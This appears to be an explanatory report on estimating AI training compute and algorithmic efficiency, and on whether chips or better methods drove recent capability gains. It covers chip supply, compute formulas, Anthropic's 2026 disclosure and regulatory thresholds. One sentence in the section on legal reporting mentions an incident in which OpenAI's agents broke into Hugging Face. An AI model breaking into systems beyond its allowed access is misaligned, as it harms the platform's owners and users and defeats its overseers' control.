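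Buyers then wait for chips, and how long depends on the queue for packaging and memory. After Nvidia records a sale, the chip takes between half a quarter and two quarters to go into service, typically about one quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Installation can be much quicker. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that it took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

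The time from a working cluster to a released model varies more. xAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. The company trained Grok 4 there and released it in July 2025, ten months after the first date and five after the second. If installation takes a typical quarter, the path from chip sale to release takes between eight months and a little over a year. This estimate is weak evidence because it comes from one lab, and xAI builds unusually fast.

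### An upper bound on a training run

A chip count can be turned into a rough limit on training compute:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about that of Nvidia's GB200 on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they achieve 35% of the peak. A run of 90 days lasts 7.8 million seconds. The result is

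100,000 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

For comparison, Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training run, the largest it knows of, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The same calculation for the whole of Colossus 2 gives about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, six times as much.

The bound is mainly useful for rejecting implausible claims. A run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 90 days would need about 1.5 million GB200s, or 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly the combined total that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had at the end of 2025.

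This bound is a poor estimate of the compute used to train any one model, because a lab almost never gives a whole site to a single run for three months. Data centres run many jobs at once and often serve several customers. A site's owner may not be its only user, or may not use it at all. Anthropic, for example, rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI. A model trained on a tenth of a site for 30 days would use one-thirtieth of the bound. A training run can also exceed the bound, because a lab can train for longer or link several sites, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed of the same chips.

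### Can chip supply explain the acceleration?

The 2023 surge in chip sales came at the right time to have contributed to the 2024 acceleration. Epoch AI dated the break in its capability index to April 2024. Models developed with chips that Nvidia sold in mid-2023 would have been released by about February 2024 on the faster estimate, or between early and late summer on the slower one. But growth in chip sales then fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, while capabilities kept rising at the faster pace through December 2025. Extra chips may have helped start the acceleration, but world supply was not growing fast enough to sustain it.

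More recent data support the same conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. GPT-5 had scored 24 points less fifteen months earlier, so the gain works out to about 19 points a year, compared with 15.5 on the trend since April 2024. Two models are too few to establish another break in the trend, but there is no sign of a matching rise in chip sales.

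World supply can be a poor guide to one lab's compute. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were gaining share. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year while the world total tripled, and Anthropic's grew faster still. Epoch AI's central estimates for Anthropic are 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and about 1.2 million a year later, nearly a sixfold increase, though the error ranges are wide. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing fourfold a year. The lab with the best-documented acceleration has therefore also had unusually fast growth in compute.

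That growth is still too slow to explain a doubling in the pace of progress. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. If training compute grew 6-fold a year instead of 4-fold, effective compute would grow 36-fold, which is only 13% faster progress on a log scale.

Doubling the pace through compute alone would take 96-fold growth in training compute in a year. Anthropic had more than 1 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. If it had taken over every other AI chip in the world, its compute would have risen at most 16-fold, or about 48-fold if the world total had then tripled again over the following year. To reach 96-fold, it would also have had to move chips from experiments and serving customers to training, and it could not have repeated any of these steps.

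Steady supply is therefore strong evidence that bigger training runs did not cause a large, lasting acceleration, but only weak evidence that they did not cause a small or brief one. It also does not rule out that a lab found better algorithms because it had more chips for experiments, since the lab could have got them by taking a growing share of world supply. If the construction boom that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027 arrives, chip supply and capabilities may speed up together, and supply data alone will not show whether the chips were the cause.

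### Chinese labs as a comparison

Chinese labs offer a partial test of how much compute matters, because American export controls restrict the chips they can buy. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The true gap is somewhat smaller. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, which would be about 120,000 chips at $25,000 each. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, and counts of chips by country don't include it.

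Despite a roughly sevenfold disadvantage, they are not far behind. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored in October 2026 where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. (Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them.)

The shortage of chips could explain the whole of a lag this size. If Chinese labs use the same algorithms as American ones but train with one-seventh of the compute, and effective compute at the frontier grows 24-fold a year, they would be log 7 ÷ log 24 = 0.61 years behind, or about seven months. But the close match between the calculated and actual lags may be luck. National totals do not show how much compute any one lab trains with. A lab with worse algorithms and a larger share of its country's chips could have the same lag, as could one that trained its model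 partly on the output of American models.

The comparison shows that a lab can be very short of chips without falling years behind, but not that such a lab could lead, because copying a known method takes far fewer experiments than discovering it.

Changes in the lag would be more informative than its size. If American labs sped up mainly by using more chips, Chinese labs without those chips should fall further behind. But they should also fall further behind if the cause were secret algorithms or AI labour that only the leaders had, so a growing lag would do little to distinguish these explanations. A lag that stayed constant through a large acceleration would be evidence against chips as the main cause, unless Chinese access to compute had also improved.

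### Lead time and reliability

Construction data can point to a rise in compute about two years before the resulting models appear, assuming a year and a half for building and at least five months for training and release. Chip sales give eight months to a year of warning, minus the reporting delay. For example, Epoch AI's late October 2026 estimate relied on data from an Nvidia quarter that had ended in July. Either source would signal a compute-driven acceleration well before capability scores could confirm it.

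Supply estimates are less reliable for a single lab than for the whole world, and less reliable still for a single model. The growth of world supply is well established, because revenue, capital spending and site surveys broadly agree, and constant errors cancel out when calculating growth rates. Estimates for a single lab are accurate to within perhaps 30% or 40% when the lab has disclosed its power capacity, as OpenAI has, and are less accurate for other labs. For a single model, supply data give only a loose upper limit on compute, so a useful estimate has to start from evidence about the model itself.

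## Finding out how much compute went into a given model

Labs usually keep a model's training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders estimate the compute from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, from the hardware and the length of the training run, or from the model's price and speed.

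### Counting parameters and tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In pretraining, each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The total is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling laws as governance clocks* gives OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula yields 6 × 1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> = 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The formula leaves out some smaller operations, but the error is probably below 20% when a lab publishes both the parameter count and the token count.

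Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. Only these active parameters count in the formula. A reader commenting on *My picture of the present in AI* puts the active share at roughly one in eight for GPT-4 and one in thirty for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. A model with 10 trillion parameters could therefore have about 1.25 trillion active parameters or about 330 billion.

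For closed models, analysts usually have to guess the number of training tokens from the model's size. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that pretraining loss falls predictably as parameters, data and compute increase, so a lab can work out how best to split a compute budget between model size and training text. A common rule is to increase both in proportion, so doubling the size quadruples the compute. But the best ratio varies with the model's design, and labs often train a smaller model on more text than that ratio calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

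Small changes in these guesses can change the compute estimate a lot. In December 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, revised his figures for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP under the formula. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about a quarter as much.

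### Multiplying hardware by time

An analyst who knows how many chips a lab used to train a model, and for how long, can estimate the training compute with the same formula that gave an upper bound for a whole data centre (chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds). Epoch AI takes the peak speed from the hardware's documentation and reports that large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of it. For runs in that range, assuming 40% introduces an error of at most a third.

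The number format can cause a larger error. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's speed but makes Nvidia's Rubin 4.4 times as fast, according to Nesov. Labs seldom disclose which format they used. Nesov's revision also changed the assumed hardware from 50,000 H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic to 25,000 working in 16-bit. For a 90-day run at 40% utilisation, the original assumption gives 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the revised one gives 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, very close to the results from parameters and tokens. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one analyst chose all the inputs to fit a single picture of the models.

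### Inferring size from price and speed

If a lab discloses nothing about training, its price list still contains a clue. Reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a larger model costs more to run:

active parameters ≈ price per token × operations per dollar ÷ (2 × markup)

The markup is the price divided by the cost of computing. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens, according to *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, and renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour in spring 2026. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a dollar bought about 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. At a markup of 1, $5 would therefore pay for running a model with 1.8 trillion active parameters on a million tokens. A markup of 2 implies 900 billion active parameters, 4 implies 450 billion, and 8 implies 225 billion. If training text rises in proportion to model size, the training compute implied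 by markups of 2 and 8 differs 16-fold.

Speed gives an upper limit on size instead. To write each token, the chips have to fetch the active parameters from memory, so

active parameters ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes per parameter × tokens per second)

Eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If a model running on them writes 50 tokens a second and stores each parameter in one byte, it has at most about 540 billion active parameters. But outsiders rarely know how many chips serve a model. Labs can also exceed this limit by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model checks at once.

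If a lab serves two of its models on similar hardware at a similar markup, their prices and speeds can show that one is much larger than the other. Estimates of training compute based on price and speed could easily be off by a factor of four in either direction.

### Why reinforcement learning makes the formulas less reliable

The factor of 6 applies to pretraining. In RL, a model first writes attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. It then learns from some of those attempts, which takes about six more. If the lab uses every attempt, each written token takes eight operations per active parameter. If it uses one attempt in ten, the average is 2.6. Outsiders know neither this share nor how many tokens the model wrote, and the attempts vary enormously in length from task to task. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the practice settings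 in which models attempt tasks, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's December post.

Estimating compute from hardware and time is also difficult. Generating text makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic speed, and chips may sit idle while a program runs the model's code or a grader scores it, so utilisation can fall well below the usual 30–50%. A grader that is itself a large model also uses compute, which only some analysts will count.

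It is also becoming harder to separate one model's training from another's. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining existing models and release successive versions of them. He also thinks Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 partly on the output of a larger Mythos model. If so, Opus 4.8's total training compute depends heavily on whether one counts the larger model's training.

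### The trend and the missing figures

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Among the five largest models at any time, it puts the total increase at about 10,000-fold. Some of this growth came from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI found had increased about 1.4-fold a year. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and that frontier models will reach that limit around 2027, so compute growth may then slow unless labs add chips faster.

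In 2024 Epoch AI tested the trend of 4- to 5-fold annual growth in training compute by extrapolating from GPT-3. The extrapolation gave 1–3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and the estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The same extrapolation gives between 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> for July 2025, and Grok 4 falls within that range at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

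Much less data is available to check the trend after Grok 4. Several labs have since released stronger models but generally publish no compute figures, so the trend increasingly depends on estimates made with the methods above. The trend also describes only the largest training runs. Epoch AI notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to have public documentation, and a lab that improves its models without enlarging them is easy to overlook.

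### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. These included models that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. McCandlish added that people had typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute. By backslashN's account, he also said that the figure includes RL. Omitting RL would have been the most obvious way for a low total to mislead.

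The slower version of Epoch AI's trend, which grows 4-fold a year from GPT-3, reaches about 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by mid-2026. Most of the year's Claude models therefore used at most a fourteenth of that. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in one training run, as AI makes research more productive. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

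Anthropic did not say which models used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and which used less. "Most" allows for exceptions, and small models count towards the majority. Nesov thinks that, under the statement, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 could have too. He takes it to mean that some earlier Opus models used less. The statement also covers only released models, and Anthropic has said that it had stronger ones in internal use.

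The statement comes from a company with a position on how governments should regulate compute, and no outsider has published an audit of it. But Anthropic has little to gain from understating the figures. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure hurts a company competitively, and he supports a lower regulatory threshold that he expects would affect Anthropic more than most developers.

The statement doesn't settle what caused the acceleration, because it limits the level of training compute but not its growth. If Anthropic trained a leading model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and its successor with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026, both would be below the limit, yet compute would have grown 4-fold. Low compute at the frontier is good evidence that Anthropic's methods are very efficient, but an observer would need dated figures for at least a few successive models to learn whether those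 methods began improving faster in 2026.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic's own fits made the new trend 1.86 times as steep as the old one if the break came at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as steep if it came at Opus 4.6. The gap between these results shows how much they depend on a single model.

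Outside analysts who converted the score to Epoch AI's public scale found Mythos Preview roughly on trend. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic had been behind the public record and may have been catching up, as xAI did in 2025. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index also gives more weight to programming and to long tasks that a model does on its own.

Anthropic did not disclose how much compute it used to train Mythos Preview, so analysts had to guess. In April, *My picture of the present in AI* speculated, based on Anthropic's overall compute supply, that training had taken about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That was feasible, since a 90-day run of that size in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation needs about 320,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have needed less than 3% of that supply, and supply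 figures cannot show which of the two took place.

Anthropic also charged about five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus, which Todd took as a sign that the model was about five times larger. A model with five times the parameters takes 5 times the training compute if the amount of text is unchanged, or 25 times if the text grows in proportion. Todd's inference also assumes the same markup on both models, which is doubtful because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to only a limited group of customers.

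A third estimate started from the hardware. The reader who commented on *My picture of the present in AI* reasoned that Anthropic had probably designed Mythos to run on Google's newest TPUs, whose memory would hold about 10 trillion parameters. The reader estimated that perhaps 800 billion of these were active, and at most about 1.2 trillion. With 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, as in Nesov's estimates for Opus, the formula gives 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

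Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

- It was a fluke. One model hardly changes the best estimate of a trend, and Anthropic may only have been catching up.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount. This would bring future progress forward, but the company could not keep doing it.
- AI models were learning general skills for long tasks, in which case scores on those tasks would go on accelerating.
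- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

He thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were a fluke or a large increase in compute. He did not think the AI tools available before Mythos Preview saved researchers enough time to have caused it. Anthropic said the advances it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI, but it withheld the technical details. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. That would fit with much of the jump coming from Mythos Preview's size, but the new methods may also have arrived too late for Opus 4.7.

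Compute figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have narrowed this list considerably. At the growth rates from the earlier example, 4-fold a year for training compute and 6-fold for efficiency, six months of progress is a √24 = 4.9-fold rise in effective compute. Two months of ordinary algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 6<sup>1/6</sup> = 1.35, so training compute would have to account for the remaining factor of 4.9 ÷ 1.35 = 3.6.

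If Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview used about 3.6 times as much compute as Opus 4.6, the extra compute could have explained the score without faster algorithmic progress. If it had reported equal compute, that would have ruled out a larger training run as the explanation, leaving better methods or a fluke.

A very high compute figure for Mythos Preview would also have been informative. If Opus 4.6 took 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as Nesov's revised numbers imply, then 10<sup>27</sup> would be a 14-fold increase and should have produced about eleven months of progress, but the index showed only six. Either Mythos Preview used less compute than that or Anthropic got unusually little from it. All of this assumes that the two models' methods are two months apart, and the gap may have been longer if Anthropic pretrained Opus 4.6 much earlier.

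The December statement makes a high estimate for Mythos Preview less likely, because the same kinds of reasoning had produced figures that were too high for other Claude models. It doesn't settle the case, since Mythos Preview may be one of the exceptions. Nesov now works through an example in which Fable 5, Anthropic's next model of this class, took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. If Mythos Preview took the same amount, that would be about four times his figure for Opus, enough for a larger training run to explain the whole jump.

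### What the law makes labs report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, training time and energy used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under an explanatory recital, compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data counts toward the total, so the total should include most of the compute that simple estimates leave out.

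These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have to publish a summary of their training data, but not the compute figure. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which can show that a model qualifies but not how far it exceeds the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and RL. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. None of these rules requires developers to disclose how many operations they used. A transparency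 report does not reliably show that a model is above the threshold, because labs publish similar documents for models that may be below it.

In early December 2026, 机器之心 still listed the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By Anthropic's account, most of its 2026 models therefore fall outside the California law's definition. McCandlish said that, because regulation relies on this threshold, it also did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended since June that the threshold for large developers be lowered to 10<sup>25</sup>.

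A lower threshold would cover more models, but the number above any fixed threshold tends to grow every year. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will cross 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, using Epoch AI's database as its main source. If public estimates are typically too high for other labs as well, such forecasts will overestimate the number of models.

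*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then testing those models to decide what safeguards they need. The December figures strengthen that argument. backslashN points out that they are a bigger problem for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters, because a secret project might need fewer chips than the drafters assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

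Publishing the figures that the EU already requires labs to record would be the simplest way to help outside observers explain an acceleration. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, according to its proposals for measuring the pace of development. Those evaluators could confirm a growth rate even if the company kept the compute of individual models secret.

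### Lead time and reliability

Outsiders usually estimate a model's compute after its release, when they can see its price and speed. Better information can take much longer. Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview came eight months after the model was announced and still left its compute unknown. Labs occasionally give earlier notice, as Anthropic did at the end of November 2026 when it announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so larger training runs may contribute more to Anthropic's progress in 2027 than they did in 2026.

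The reliability of a compute estimate depends mostly on what the lab discloses. If the lab publishes the parameter count and the number of training tokens, and the model was trained with little reinforcement learning, the estimate is good enough for almost any purpose. An estimate for a closed model could realistically be off by a factor of four. Comparing one year's closed model with the next can combine two such errors, and if they are independent, the estimated growth rate may be off by a factor of about seven.

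That is still accurate enough to test the most extreme explanation, that compute alone doubled the pace of progress. In the earlier example, this would take 96-fold growth in a year instead of 4-fold, a difference of 24 times. But a 30% acceleration takes only 10-fold growth, or 2.5 times the usual rate, which the error can easily hide. The error also carries over into estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If the estimate of training compute is four times too high, the estimate of efficiency will be four times too low.

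## Estimating the trend in algorithmic efficiency

Analysts who have even a rough estimate of a model's training compute can estimate its algorithmic efficiency from the part of its capability that compute does not explain. If that part starts growing faster while training compute stays on trend, the acceleration probably comes from better methods or better data. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because the data are poor, but also because the studies measure different things and because compute and algorithms are harder to separate than the formula for effective compute suggests.

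### Calculating the residual

A simple method assumes that a model gains a fixed number of points on a capability index each time its training compute grows tenfold:

capability = *k* × log<sub>10</sub>(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the number of points per tenfold increase, and *b* rises with better methods and data.

Suppose *k* is 10 and a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP scores 140. A later model scores 150 with only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Halving the compute lowers the score by 10 × log<sub>10</sub>(2) ≈ 3 points, so with unchanged methods the later model would have scored about 137. The other 13 points are the residual. With the old methods, a score of 150 would have taken 10<sup>13/10</sup>, or about 20, times as much compute (10<sup>27</sup> FLOP), so the later model's methods are about 20 times as efficient.

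The result depends heavily on *k*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study behind the ECI, estimates it from three generations of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods and data, so differences in score within a generation should come from compute alone. Comparing unrelated models would not work, because newer ones tend to have both more compute and better methods. The three values of *k*, converted to ECI points, are about 10, 11 and 6.6. In the example, a *k* of 11 would lower the gain to 16-fold, and 6.6 would raise it to 65-fold.

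The same subtraction can help explain the acceleration of 2024. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and *k* is 10, compute adds 7 points a year. The ECI record rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024, which leaves 1.3 points for methods and data, equivalent to efficiency growth of about 1.3-fold a year. Afterward it rose by 15.5 points a year, which leaves 8.5 points, equivalent to efficiency growth of about 7-fold a year. If *k* were 6.6, efficiency growth would instead have gone from 3.6-fold to 45-fold a year.

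The two values of *k* give very different rates, but efficiency growth accelerates with both. With *k* at 10, compute growth would have had to jump from 5-fold to about 26-fold a year to supply the extra 7.2 points a year, and Epoch AI's data show no such jump. The calculation is biased, though, because reasoning models use more compute for each answer and the formula counts the resulting gains as better methods.

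### The main estimates

The usual historical figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which used data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Epoch AI, the study found that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance fell about threefold a year. It assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this false assumption could bias the rate substantially in either direction, and Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating. But Whitfill and colleagues also estimated about threefold a year using their own model, with an interval of 2 to 40.

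In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Ho, put the rate at about sixfold. It applied the residual method to the most capable models of each period, excluding those that learned from a stronger model's output. Using the models with the highest *b* instead gave a ninefold rate. The estimates differ because a lab can have the most capable model by using a lot of compute with mediocre methods.

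Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. For each of a dozen levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted by his judgement of each slope's quality was close to 60-fold.

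| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining performance, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Capability index, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Capability index, models with the best methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Compute needed to match an earlier model, 2023–2025 (median) | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000, depending on the level |

A reader objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove Scher's result. Meta and xAI were widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match these models with much less compute. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause.

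The reader's other criticism, that the slopes vary too much to trust, is stronger. Including Grok 4 makes some of them absurdly steep. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 5<sup>12</sup>-fold, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. The gap shows that OpenAI was more efficient than xAI rather than how much the whole field improved in a month.

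Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. He and his critic were closer than one would expect from their argument. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model, would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and his critic predicted 13-fold.

How fast followers catch up affects how quickly dangerous capabilities spread. It is less useful for explaining an acceleration at the frontier, because copying an advance is easier than discovering it.

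Ho's best guess is that efficiency, counting RL as well as pretraining, grows about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He points out that this is hard to reconcile with their designs, which are quite similar. He thinks better data and innovations that work best at large scale explain much of the discrepancy.

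### When compute growth looks like algorithmic progress

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested which innovations produced the historical efficiency gains. They trained small transformers with individual improvements removed and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The improvements and the switch from LSTMs, the leading earlier network design, to transformers together gave a 7.9-fold gain, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly duplicated one another.

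The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which is a likely source of the missing gains. In experiments that trained both at several sizes, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical large training run in 2023, the advantage is 352-fold.

A second innovation of this kind, the 2022 correction to the rule for splitting compute between model size and training text, adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. These two changes account for 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. Together, the reconstructed gains come to 3,360-fold, about 6.5 times less than the earlier estimate.

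A scale-dependent innovation can distort the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose *k* was 10 for an old design but is 12 for a new one that every lab already uses. If training compute grows 5-fold in a year, an observer who still assumes 10 expects a gain of 7 points but sees 8.4. The extra 1.4 points look like a 1.4-fold rise in efficiency, even though algorithms did not improve that year. If compute grows 25-fold the following year, the extra gain rises to 2.8 points, and algorithmic progress appears twice as fast.

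Using a *k* of 12 would remove the illusion, so the measured rate depends on the baseline method. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, labs train the same kind of modern transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to simpler transformers. Both figures are correct, but only the second shows that the labs have stopped finding better methods.

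This weakens the distinction between compute-driven and algorithm-driven progress. The growth identity adds the contributions of compute and efficiency, but a scale-dependent method contributes only in combination with compute, so no formula can divide the joint gain between them. Scale dependence also means that a slowdown in compute would slow measured algorithmic progress, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, though for a different reason.

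The distinction is still useful for sudden changes. A scale-dependent method alone could explain the acceleration of 2024 only if tenfold more compute had begun to add about 20 points instead of 10. That change would have required a major new method. Reinforcement learning might have been one, and the resulting progress would have been partly algorithmic in origin even if it continued only because labs kept adding compute.

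The experimental evidence is also limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so small errors in the LSTM slope would change the result considerably. Their study ends in 2023 and does not cover RL. Ho adds that in the year before he wrote, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence cannot easily explain.

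### Open-weight models, distillation and data

A more direct check is to compare models from different years that took the same amount of compute to train, because growth in scale can't then explain the improvement. Open-weight models suit this because developers often publish their parameter and token counts. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. Both used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that the improvement is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

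Part of that gain may have come from other models' compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability and used 3% of its training compute. An analyst who counts only the small model's training would see a 33-fold gain in efficiency, even though both models had to be trained. Open-weight models could therefore appear to progress faster when they have stronger models to learn from, and few developers disclose whether they used distillation.

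Longer reasoning at run time has a similar effect. Scher compared two open-weight models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it reasons before it answers, and it wrote so many more tokens that it cost more to run at a similar price per token. Some of the apparent saving in training was therefore offset by the higher cost to the user of running the model.

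Data quality further complicates the estimate. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute does not explain. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment by Patel and Han that separates the effect of data from that of training recipes. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year.

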